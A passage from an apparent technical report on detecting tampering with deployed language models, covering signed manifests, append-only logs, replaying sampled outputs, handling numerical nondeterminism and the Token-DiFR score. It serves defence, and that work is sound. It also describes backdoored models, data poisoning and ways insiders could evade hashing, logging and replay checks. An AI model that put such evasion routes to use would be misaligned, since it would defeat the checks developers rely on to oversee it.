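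The processor used for quantisation can affect the weights themselves. Some processors calculate a·b + c in one step and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. Quantisation software repeats this calculation many times to choose a scale for each group of weights, and a small rounding difference can change the scale it chooses. Even without tampering, conversions on two different processors produced different files in three of the four formats that Liu and Tsai tested.

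The problem was largely fixable. One compiler setting made the files identical on both processors, with no measurable loss of quality. In a trial with four Qwen models, the researchers used that setting and the exact precision of each part of the model to reproduce seven of eight files bit for bit on an x86 processor. They also needed the publisher's own calibration file, which identifies the most important weights. When they recalculated a calibration file from the same text, it differed slightly from the original, and 141 of the 335 parts of the quantised model changed.

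Accepting files that are merely close to the expected result is much weaker than requiring an exact match. Liu and Tsai found that changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, if spread evenly across the model, could go undetected among the differences between honest conversions. A targeted change evaded their statistical test altogether.

A developer is much better placed than those outsiders because it controls the whole conversion. It can record the quantisation software, build settings, processor type and calibration file in the manifest, then have a second team repeat the conversion on a separate machine and compare the results. One dishonest engineer could not then substitute a poisoned quantised file unnoticed. The comparison still wouldn't detect a backdoor in the original weights, because a correct conversion preserves it.

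### Changes after the weights have loaded

A check at loading time cannot detect a later change in the accelerator's memory, such as the bit flips in GPUHammer. Repeating the check while the model is running could catch such changes, but hashing a large model on an ordinary processor is slow. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds. At that speed, assuming four bytes per weight, hashing a 1 TB model would take over an hour. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) also describes processor-based checks as impractical at every stage for models of that size.

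Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, builds the Merkle tree on the graphics processor, which can calculate different parts of the tree in parallel. It checked models up to 269 times faster than their CPU-based method. Gan and Ghodsi argue that the threat from insiders justifies checking a model before every use, and cite the ByteDance intern as an example. Sentry can also hash each layer separately, which would show where a change had occurred.

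Sentry is designed to detect tampering that happens before the weights reach the accelerator. A developer could presumably repeat the hash calculation every hour, which would limit how long a lasting change could go unnoticed, but an attacker could alter the weights and restore them between checks. Gan and Ghodsi also assume the machine doing the checking is secure. An intruder who controls the inference server could make it report the expected hash whatever its memory contains. Secure hardware would make this harder, and a replay check on another machine avoids relying on the server's report.

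### Insiders who can sign

Signing does little to stop an insider who holds the signing key or an intruder who steals it, because either can sign an altered release and every server will accept it. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as a case where attackers were able to sign malicious software.

The signing tool Sigstore reduces the risk of key theft by replacing long-lived keys with temporary certificates. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training system obtains a certificate that is linked to its own identity or the developer's and lasts only long enough to sign one model. However, an insider who can log in under an approved identity can still obtain a certificate.

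Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, so a company can see if a rogue insider releases a model under its name. Sigstore presents the log as a way to stop such releases, but someone at the company still has to notice the unauthorised entry. The altered model may already be answering users by then, unless the servers wait for that person to respond. Google adds that a public log prevents a publisher from showing different models to different users. Inside a company, it could similarly prevent an insider from giving the verifier one manifest and the servers another.

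Requiring several signatures can stop a bad release before it reaches users. Suppose each authorised signer has a 5% chance of being dishonest or having a stolen account. If two must sign and their risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The risks are rarely independent in a real company, because two engineers may use the same login system and an executive may be able to pressure both.

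*From Pilots to Production* (2026), on sharing AI software between research institutions, describes a similar arrangement in which publishers and reviewers both sign an application and each site decides which reviewers it trusts. A developer could set its servers to require signatures from the engineers who built the release, the team that tested it and the security department. Anyone who can change this rule could remove the requirement, so changing it should also need several signatures.

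The second signature adds little protection if the signer approves the model without checking it. Nobody can inspect 500 billion weights by eye, but a signer can independently recompute the hashes and confirm that the safety tests ran on the same files. CoSAI's scheme allows a signed claim that a model with a certain hash achieved a certain test score, which the second signer can then check.

NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so checking the signature won't detect a change made between training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing both at the end of training and at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. If the hashes signed at those two points differ, the company needs a record of an approved conversion that explains the difference.

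These measures protect best against one employee acting alone. An executive with authority over all the signers, or several employees working together, could still approve an altered release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service. *Expert Survey* (2025) lists approval by several people among the research priorities for controlling access to weights.

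### A poisoned but approved release

Signatures from honest signers do not protect against a backdoor planted during training, because the backdoor is already in the weights they approve. Google therefore limits its assurance about signed models to cases in which nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, planted an ordinary backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model. When triggered, the backdoor made the model reveal a project's credentials. Comparing that copy with Alibaba's original hashes would have shown a mismatch, but the hashes would have matched if someone had planted the same backdoor during Alibaba's own training.

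Strict signing rules may encourage an insider to act earlier, before there is a finished model to compare against. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoning the later stages of training usually requires inside access, because most of the data used there is private. They think companies probably vet this data less carefully than the public text used earlier.

They suggest auditing the training data and the finished model. A data audit combines filters for suspicious content with records of where each dataset came from, and a developer could include hashes of those datasets in the manifest. The records would expose a later substitution, but an authentic dataset can still contain poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. Finding so few documents in a large collection is difficult. In another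 experiment, a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

An audit of the finished model can test its answers for suspicious behaviour or search the weights for signs of a backdoor. The tests may never include the input that triggers the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne consider methods for both kinds of audit significantly underdeveloped. A clean result makes a backdoor less likely, but it is hard to estimate how much less likely when nobody knows how many backdoors the audit would miss.

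Once someone finds the backdoor, the manifest identifies every version that came from the poisoned weights, and the servers' records show where each one ran. If the developer also signed its records of the training data, investigators can search them for the backdoor's source without worrying that someone has rewritten them.

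## Recording outputs and rechecking a random sample

A developer cannot rely on what a compromised inference server reports about itself. The system that Rinberg and colleagues propose therefore rechecks the server's answers on another machine, in three steps:

1. The API server logs every input and output, with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server picks log entries at random and reruns them on a trusted copy of the release.
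3. The security team investigates any large differences.

### How the replay works

The verification server gives the model the logged request and answer together, and the model computes the logits for every position in a single pass. The server then uses the seed to work out which token the sampler should have picked at each position, given the logged text before it, and compares that token with the one in the log. A scoring rule allows for small numerical differences between honest runs. If the server generated a new answer instead, one harmless difference would spoil the rest of the comparison, because a model that has written "the cat sat on" will continue differently from one that has written "the cat sat beside".

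A single pass takes less computing than generating the answer because the hardware processes all the positions at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that the hardware can process three to five times as much text this way as it can generate in the same time when the texts are short, and more when they are long. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) estimate that a check in *VeriLLM*, their system for checking models that run on strangers' computers, takes about 1% of the original generation time. The two estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Even on the less favourable estimate, rechecking 1% of answers would add about 0.3% to the computing needed to generate them.

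The log has to record everything that affects the choice of tokens. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) adds the type of accelerator and the exact weights in their deployed number format to the list. The paper reports that a verifier with this information can reproduce outputs from NVIDIA hardware bit for bit, as long as the serving software avoids floating-point atomic operations. The verifier can use identical hardware or imitate its rounding in software. Imitation is practical because the verifier reruns only a small sample.

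Verification also depends on the sampling software. Rinberg and colleagues cite Ollama, a program for running models locally, which can skip the random draw when only one candidate token is left. If the verifier makes that draw anyway, its later draws may not match those used for the rest of the answer. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large model to accept or reject, also complicates verification. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft token, so there is more than one legitimate answer.

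### Signing each answer

A developer can also sign a short record of each answer. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a record with the time, the device's identifier, the numerical precision, the version of the serving software, and hashes of the query, the response and the weights manifest.

Chat services usually send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing. If the server signed each piece separately, an intruder could drop some of them or change their order. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, an extension for existing AI services, avoids this by linking the pieces in a chain:

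chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ hᵢ)

Here H is a hash function and hᵢ is the hash of piece i together with its position. The chain starts from a hash of the request, which ties the answer to that request. Adding, removing or reordering pieces changes the final value, and an answer that is cut short lacks the final signature. To guard against an insider turning signing off, a client can mark the signature as required, and a service that cannot sign should then return an error.

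Companies sometimes edit answers for good reasons, for example when a safety filter removes a passage. In AEX, a trusted filter signs a statement that links the original answer to the edited one. An investigator can then tell an authorised edit from tampering, unless the attacker controls the filter.

Guan accepts that a signature proves only who signed an answer, not that the approved model computed it. The inference server should not control the signing key, because if the server were compromised, it could then sign anything.

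*Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes keeping the signing key inside a security chip that never releases it. This prevents an intruder from copying the key and using it elsewhere after the developer has removed their access. But while the intruder controls the server, they may be able to give the chip false records to sign. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the key on a trusted logging device. An intruder on the inference server could still send an altered answer, but the device would record and sign it, and the replay check could detect the alteration.

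*EigenAI* (2026) requires t out of n key holders to cooperate, for example three out of five, to protect against a break-in at the service that holds the keys. People can't approve every answer on a busy AI service, so the holders would have to be machines. Splitting the key between five machines adds little protection if one administrator can log in to all of them. Human approval is more realistic for rare decisions, such as changing the sampling rate.

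Signing does not have to slow a service much. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, tested signed receipts for checking AI bills. Processing outside the model took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, and throughput stayed between 94% and 107% of the unprotected system's.

### Append-only logs

An attacker could escape detection by deleting the record of an altered answer before the verifier samples it. An append-only log accepts new entries but makes changes to old ones visible. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a log that ties each new entry to the log's previous state and covers all entries with a Merkle tree, so deleting or reordering entries changes the tree's root.

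In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a small prototype that collects records into batches. It signs each batch's root along with the number of records, their first and last sequence numbers, and a hash of the previous batch's statement. Sealing a batch of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro chip, and checking that a record belonged to the batch took about four microseconds.

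The prototype handled about 27,200 requests a second when it answered before the record had reached permanent storage, but a crash could lose the latest records. When it waited for storage, it handled about 242 a second, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds, which few chatbot users would notice. A service with 10 million responses a day averages about 116 a second, so one log that waits for storage could keep up until traffic reached roughly twice the average. Beyond that, the developer would need more logs or would have to save records in groups.

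The prototype also stops completely if it fails to save a record, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence. This protects integrity but reduces availability, since a storage fault can take the service offline.

Beshane notes that whoever holds the log's signing key could still leave out records before sealing a batch or show different histories to different people, and that someone could restore an older valid copy of the whole log. An outside witness makes the last two attacks much harder by keeping its own copy of each signed root and rejecting any conflicting root. The witness doesn't need to see any conversations, because it receives only the roots, which are a few dozen bytes each.

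A witness cannot detect that a record was never entered in the log. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes receipts for the actions of AI agents, acknowledges that an empty log looks the same whether an agent did nothing or acted where nobody was recording. Its scheme also cannot detect receipts that the log's operator withholds.

To find missing records, the developer needs evidence from someone else who saw the answer. In Du and colleagues' system, both sides sign each handover of a request, and either can later show an auditor its own copy. In a test, their auditor rejected all 1,600 attack attempts, although all carried valid signatures. Customers can also help by keeping signed receipts and asking the developer to produce the matching log entries.

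The developer can also test whether the log is complete. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor sends requests while posing as an ordinary user. Staff could do this from test accounts and check that every answer they receive matches a log entry. They would soon notice if the service failed to log a large share of its traffic, but not if it left out only one customer's answers. Complete logging is still a research topic, and a RAND researcher led a session on it at *AViD Workshop 2026*.

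### Insiders who could defeat the check

The table lists the conditions that the replay check depends on and the insiders who could break each one. The conditions and most of the countermeasures come from Rinberg and colleagues.

| Condition | Insider who could break it | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| The verification server runs honest code | Its administrator, or an engineer who updates its software | Separate staff; an isolated machine; simple code that rarely changes; a second verifier under another team |
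| The log is complete and matches what users received | An administrator of the API server or log | Signing key on a separate device; outside copies of the signed roots; test accounts |
| Nobody can predict or influence the sample | An engineer who maintains the selection software, or anyone who can read its key | Selection after the log has sealed the entry; a split key; random draws that others can check |
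| Every output has a matching input | A network engineer who can open another route out of the data centre | A gateway that releases one answer per request; blocks on all other outgoing traffic |
| The attacker cannot choose the seed | Anyone who controls the inference server, if it generates its own seeds | Seeds from another machine; a limit on retries and a record of each one |

Rinberg and colleagues warn that the guarantees weaken sharply if an attacker can influence the random choices set by the seed, because the attacker can then steer the output while each token still looks legitimate.

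Separate staffing probably matters most. If the engineers who run the inference servers have no rights over the log or the verifier, a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice or must steal a second account. Rinberg and colleagues suggest several verification servers, each run by an independent team of engineers or AI agents. Two teams of agents that use the same model may be less independent than they seem, since the same inputs may mislead both.

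Isolating the verification server makes it harder to attack but slows detection. If it connects to the rest of the network only once a day, an altered model could answer users for up to a day before anyone checks its responses. A developer could run one connected verifier to detect changes quickly and an isolated one to check the first one's results.

The random selection has to be unpredictable, and auditors have to be able to check it afterwards. Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function, which turns a secret key and an input into a random-looking number, plus a proof that the number is correct. A developer could apply this function to each sealed log entry and recheck the entry if the number falls below a threshold. Nobody without the key could predict which entries would be chosen, and an auditor could later confirm that nobody had removed an entry from the sample. Rinberg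 and colleagues think that making the selection inside protected hardware would almost certainly be enough.

An honest verifier may also become careless. Nearly every check passes, so a verifier that reports "match" without checking will nearly always be right. Wang and colleagues call this lazy verification. Their system requires verifiers to commit to their results and then reveal randomly chosen internal values, which they can supply only if they have run the model. Inside a company, a simpler test is to slip altered records into the verifier's queue and see whether it reports them.

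VeriLLM uses the same machines to generate and check answers, which suits a developer less well. A machine usually cannot detect which job it is doing, so it has little chance to run correctly only during checks. A developer that reused its ordinary servers this way would need less hardware. But if an attacker had altered all of them, the checking machine would reproduce the altered answer and report a match.

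### How many altered answers a sample catches

Suppose the verifier checks each response with probability p, independently of the others, and that an altered response always fails when checked. An attacker who alters k responses escapes only if the verifier skips all k of them, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a sampling rate of p = 1% with k = 10 altered responses, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The table gives the chance for other values of p and k.

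| Altered responses | 0.1% checked | 1% checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Broad tampering is therefore easy to catch. If an intruder replaces the model for every user of a service with 10 million responses a day, the verifier selects an altered response about once a second. The delay before an alarm depends mainly on how long the verifier takes to process its queue. If the intruder alters only 1% of responses, the verifier still selects about 1,000 altered responses a day, or one every minute and a half.

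The number of checks needed barely depends on total traffic. Rinberg and colleagues do the same calculation from the verifier's side and find that if 1% of messages are malicious, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one, whether the service sends a million messages a day or a billion. To collect at least 100 malicious messages with the same confidence, perhaps to build a stronger case, the verifier needs 12,460 checks.

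Rare, targeted tampering is much harder to catch. An attacker who plants one vulnerable line of code in one answer has a 99% chance of escaping a 1% sample. If he alters ten answers to the same customer every day, his chance of escaping is about 90% on the first day but only 5% after a month.

The figures are also too high if an altered response sometimes passes its check. If the check catches a fraction d of the altered responses it examines, p in the formula becomes p × d. With 1% of responses checked and d = 50%, the chance of catching at least one of 100 altered responses falls from 63% to 39%.

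A small chance of being caught may still deter some attackers. Rinberg and colleagues compare random checks to an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates never know when the guard is watching. They note that random checks deter an attacker only if he cannot succeed with a single action and the expected penalty for being caught is high. Deterrence therefore does little against a foreign intelligence officer using a stolen password, who has much less to lose than an employee who might go to prison.

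### Checking sensitive traffic more often

A developer can improve its odds of catching targeted attacks by checking sensitive traffic, such as code written for government agencies, more often. Suppose such traffic makes up 2% of the 10 million daily responses, or 200,000. Checking 20% of it takes 40,000 checks a day. If the developer checks 0.6% of everything else, the total is about 99,000, slightly fewer than the 100,000 that a flat 1% would require.

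The chance of catching at least one of ten altered responses in the sensitive traffic rises from 9.6% to 89%. In the rest of the traffic, the chance of catching at least one of 100 drops from 63% to 45%. This trade seems worthwhile if one altered response could do serious harm in the sensitive group and very little elsewhere. But the developer has to guess correctly which traffic an attacker would target. The API server or another trusted machine should sort the traffic, because a compromised inference server could label its altered responses as routine.

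For the most sensitive traffic, a developer could check every answer before sending it. Rinberg and colleagues describe a version where the verification server holds back outgoing messages, and the inference server tries again when one fails the check. This can stop an altered answer from reaching the user, whereas checking a random sample usually detects it afterwards. But the user has to wait for the check, and a fault in the verifier can interrupt the service.

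### False alarms

Rechecks sometimes fail responses that nobody tampered with. At 10 million responses a day, a 1% sample means 100,000 checks. If one untampered response in 10,000 fails, the security team gets ten false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate. If one in 100 fails, the team would get 1,000 a day and would probably start ignoring them. False alarms also increase with the sampling rate, so checking 5% of responses would bring 50 a day even at the lower failure rate.

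These rates are per response, whereas Rinberg and colleagues report their false-positive rates per token. If the check wrongly flags one token in 10,000, and any flagged token sets off an alarm, a 500-token response has a 4.9% chance of setting off a false alarm (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Checking 100,000 such responses a day would produce almost 4,900 false alarms.

The verifier therefore has to combine the token scores before raising an alarm. Averaging over a whole response reduces false alarms, but it can hide one altered line in a long program. Acting on the worst token makes that line easier to catch but causes more false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues say that no method is best for every attack, because an attacker may target one user or spread the changes across everything one processor produces. They leave the choice to the security team.

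Even at ten false alarms a day, most alarms during a small attack will be false. If someone alters 100 responses in a day, the sample will include one of them on average, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real.

Grouping alarms by server helps detect an attacker who has altered one machine. If the ten false alarms fall at random across 1,000 servers, the chance that any two come from the same server on the same day is only about 4%, so a pair of alarms from one server deserves more attention than either would alone. Grouping does not help if the attacker has altered the system prompt for every server, but in that case the number of alarms will probably jump.

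### From alarm to rollback

Rinberg and colleagues concentrate on detection and only outline how to respond to a failed check. A failed check does not prove an attack, so a sensible first step is to repeat it on another trusted machine, then check more answers from the same server. If many fail, the server has a bug or someone has altered it. If all of them pass, the alarm was probably false, but a single targeted edit would produce the same result. The analyst should therefore also read the flagged answer, especially if it contains code or instructions that someone may act on.

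If the suspicion holds up, Rinberg and colleagues recommend isolating the affected machines and examining their settings, code changes and access logs. They also suggest limiting how much output the users involved can receive. This limit makes sense when the attacker is smuggling out weights, since the user may be an accomplice, but a user who received tampered answers is more likely to be a victim.

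The team should take the server out of service without restarting it, because a restart would erase any altered weights or code that existed only in memory. It should copy the memory, disk, settings and relevant log entries to storage that the server's administrators cannot change. Investigators can later check the log entries against the outside copies of the log's signed roots to see whether anyone rewrote them during the investigation. Since an insider may be responsible, the people who run the suspect server should not lead the inquiry.

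Signed records from different machines can narrow down where the change happened. Du and colleagues use such records to report a range of parties who could have caused a fault. Similarly, if the inference server and the API server recorded different hashes for the same answer, someone changed the text between them or one of the records is false. If the hashes match but the replay fails, investigators should start with the inference server and the input it received.

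The team also has to find out how many users the attack affected, which it can do by replaying every logged response from the suspect server instead of a sample. If the server handled 10,000 responses a day for two weeks, the verifier has 140,000 to check, which is less than a day and a half of its normal work. The developer can then notify the users who received altered responses.

The developer restores the service by moving traffic to clean machines and reloading the weights, prompts and code listed in the signed manifest. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend freezing the affected accounts and replacing keys. If the intruder may have tampered with the current code before anyone approved it, they suggest using a version from before the break-in as the verifier's reference. The developer could also run that version on its servers, although it may lack recent security fixes.

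### The privacy cost

The verifier needs the full text of a conversation to replay it, but text takes up little space. At 2 kilobytes per message, the average that Rinberg and colleagues assume, 10 million responses a day take up about 20 gigabytes. Methods that also store the model's scores need far more space. *IMMACULATE* puts this at about 1 kilobyte per token for the largest open-source models, or 5 terabytes a day for 10 million responses of 500 tokens each. The greater problem is that the log gathers users' conversations in one place, where an insider or intruder could read them.

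Storing only hashes would avoid this, but the verifier cannot replay a request from its hash. Beshane also warns that hashes do not protect information that is easy to guess, since anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

As a compromise, the developer can keep the hashes permanently and the encrypted text for a short time. If the verifier draws its sample within an hour, the developer can delete the other 99% of conversations the same day. But investigators who discover an attack two weeks later could no longer replay the deleted conversations to find out who was affected.

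Some customers may refuse to let a provider keep any of their text, and those with the most sensitive work seem most likely to refuse. For them, the developer could check each answer before sending it, then delete the text and keep only a hash of it and the result of the check.

Most checks do not require a person to read anything, but ten false alarms a day could still mean that staff read ten innocent conversations. A lower false-positive rate therefore also protects privacy. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under a pseudonym for each user and prioritising closer review when the count passes a set limit. The pseudonyms change after each short period so that staff cannot follow a user over time, but this could also hide an attacker who alters only a few of one customer's answers each month.

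## Telling tampering from numerical noise

A verifier that reruns a response with the same weights, prompt and seed often gets a slightly different result, even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) replayed 250 honest responses from each of four models and found at least one mismatched token in 41% to 87% of them, depending on the model. At those rates, a developer that checked 100,000 honest responses a day and treated every mismatch as an attack would get at least 41,000 false alarms a day. The developer can avoid this by making the model's arithmetic exactly repeatable, or by measuring how large the honest differences are and flagging only larger ones.

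### Why honest reruns differ

Models do their arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The order of addition can therefore change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and getting 102 different totals.

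Thinking Machines Lab found that parallel processing is not the main cause of numerical noise in language models, though it is a common explanation. The explanation is that an accelerator's many cores might finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of additions. But the forward pass, the calculation that turns text into logits, normally contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will give exactly the same answers.

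Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch grows when the service is busy. Each core can add up all the numbers for its own share of a large batch, but that would leave some cores idle with a small batch, so the software then splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial sums. This changes the order of addition, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

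Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B and got 80 distinct outputs. The temperature was zero, so the model always chose the highest-scoring token, with no random sampling. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses also change with the number and type of graphics processors. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

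Mixture-of-experts models may be noisier still. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts they use. Experts also have limited capacity, so the choice can depend on other requests in the batch. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found mismatches on 1.65% and 1.75% of tokens in two mixture-of-experts models, compared with 0.40% and 0.55% in two models without experts. They consider expert routing a plausible explanation, but four models that also differ in other ways are too few to confirm it.

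### Making reruns identical

The programs that do the arithmetic on an accelerator are called kernels. A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the post, the 1,000 runs then produced one output instead of 80, but one task took 42 seconds instead of 26.

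The team behind SGLang, a popular program for serving models, adopted the kernels in September 2025 (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for SGLang's version. *CoRun* (2026) attributes most of the slowdown in a large Qwen model to matrix multiplication and attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones.

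Xin and colleagues built a faster system, Detent. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving software switches between them as the batch changes, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, avoid this by always using one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent instead fixes only the few settings that let the batch affect the choice of kernel. On Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary settings, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports minimal overhead for its own batch-invariant kernels.

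Replay can also introduce numerical differences, because the server writes an answer one token at a time while the verifier reads the whole text in a single pass, and the two procedures can group the additions differently. Xin and colleagues' seeded outputs matched bit for bit on rescoring, so their method covers this case too. *Vosti* (2026) offers stronger assurance for a fixed model and configuration, with machine-checked proofs that batch size, scheduling and reuse of stored results do not change the logits.

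With exact repeatability, verification becomes what *EigenAI* calls a simple equality check. The verifier doesn't have to allow for numerical noise, so an attacker can't pass off tampering as noise. But repeatable generation is slower, and the developer has to use it for every response it might check, even if it checks only 1% of them. The developer might want to limit the slowdown to sensitive traffic, but current software makes this difficult. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a deterministic answer. The server ran the whole batch on the slower kernels, and its output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second. *LLM-42* proposes generating all text at normal speed, then checking only the answers that have to be deterministic and redoing them if necessary.

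Batch-invariant kernels also guarantee identical results only when the hardware type and software are the same. A developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip needs either a matching verifier for each kind or a test that tolerates small differences. Karvonen and colleagues expect such tests to remain necessary.

### Scoring a token against the seed

Karvonen and colleagues' test is called Token-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference". It is designed for samplers that add random noise to the logits, as vLLM's does. The seed fixes a noise value gᵢ for every token i, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve known as the Gumbel distribution. The sampler calculates

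sᵢ = zᵢ + T · gᵢ

where zᵢ is the logit and T the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, this procedure chooses each token exactly as often as the softmax formula says it should.

The verifier computes its own logits, regenerates the same noise from the seed and finds the token v with the highest total. If the log contains token c, its score is the amount by which c falls short:

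δ = s(v) − s(c)

The score is zero when the tokens match. Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are three candidates:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise | Total | Score if it appears in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 56% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.5 | 34% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 9% | −0.3 | −0.1 | 2.5 |

The verifier expects token B. Token C would not look strange to a reader, since the model picks it about one time in 11, but with this seed its score is 2.5 below B's.

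Rounding changes the logits slightly, so it usually affects the choice only when two totals nearly tie. Suppose the noise for A were 0.39, which would give A a total of 2.39 against 2.40 for B. If rounding on the server raised A's logit to 2.01 and lowered B's to 1.49, the totals would swap and the server would write A. The verifier would still expect B, but A's score would be only 0.01, which rounding easily explains. For rounding to explain a score of 2.5, it would have to change the gap between the two logits by at least 2.5.

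Samplers often exclude unlikely tokens before choosing one. If the log contains a token that the verifier's filter excludes, that token's score is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues cap very high scores so that a few don't dominate the average.

They adapt the idea to samplers that use a running total of probabilities, such as the one that produced "The cat slept" with u = 0.72. In that example, "slept" covered the range from 0.6 to 0.9 and "sang" the range from 0.9 to 1. If the log records "sang", the verifier checks whether rounding could have moved u across the boundary at 0.9. That is practically impossible for u = 0.72 but would be plausible for u = 0.899. For one common form of speculative decoding, they propose that the server also record whether it accepted, replaced or added each token, but have not tested this.

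### Setting the threshold

To decide which scores are suspicious, the developer first calibrates the test by running the approved release on trusted machines, replaying the outputs and recording the scores. It then chooses a false-positive rate, which is the share of honest results it is willing to flag, and sets the threshold so that only that share exceeds it. A single token usually provides little evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over a batch of tokens from one or more responses.

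Researchers often summarise such a test by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen tampered batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A high AUC can be misleading because it includes thresholds that would cause far too many false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also calculate it using only false-positive rates below 1%, scaled so that 0.5 still means chance. With 300 tokens from a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR's AUC is 0.9993 overall but 0.977 in the stricter range. With 1,000 tokens, both round to 1. Even a 1% rate would produce too many false alarms on a busy service, so a developer would want an even stricter threshold or would have to combine evidence from several responses.

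Calibration also means deciding which differences to accept. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face software instead of vLLM, the differences were about as large as those from lowering the precision of the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so they excluded those runs from their main comparison. Accepting even one noisy configuration can make a developer's whole check less sensitive, and an insider might arrange this on purpose. The signed manifest should therefore cover the threshold and the calibration data as well as the model.

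How the verifier caps extreme scores also matters. Karvonen and colleagues found that a good cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five, but the best cap differed between types of change. They could choose the cap using examples of the change they wanted to detect, whereas a developer doesn't know what an attacker will do. The researchers recommend running several versions of the score side by side.

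### What Token-DiFR detects

In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The reference runs used Nvidia's H200 accelerator. Other honest runs used the older A100 or split the model across four accelerators. Karvonen and colleagues then changed one setting at a time. The table gives the share of tokens that still matched across the three models. It also gives the AUC on Qwen3-30B-A3B at false-positive rates below 1%, with honest runs from mixed hardware.

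| Change | Tokens that still matched | AUC, 300 tokens | AUC, 1,000 tokens | AUC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 76–85% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 92–93% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cache stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 96–97% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97–99% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the model often gives one token nearly all the probability. The test therefore needs a lot of text. Honest runs usually matched on over 98% of tokens, but the figure fell to 97% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100s and 95% with the Hugging Face software. With the temperature altered to 1.1 on an H200, the same model matched on 99% of tokens, which is more than some of the honest runs did.

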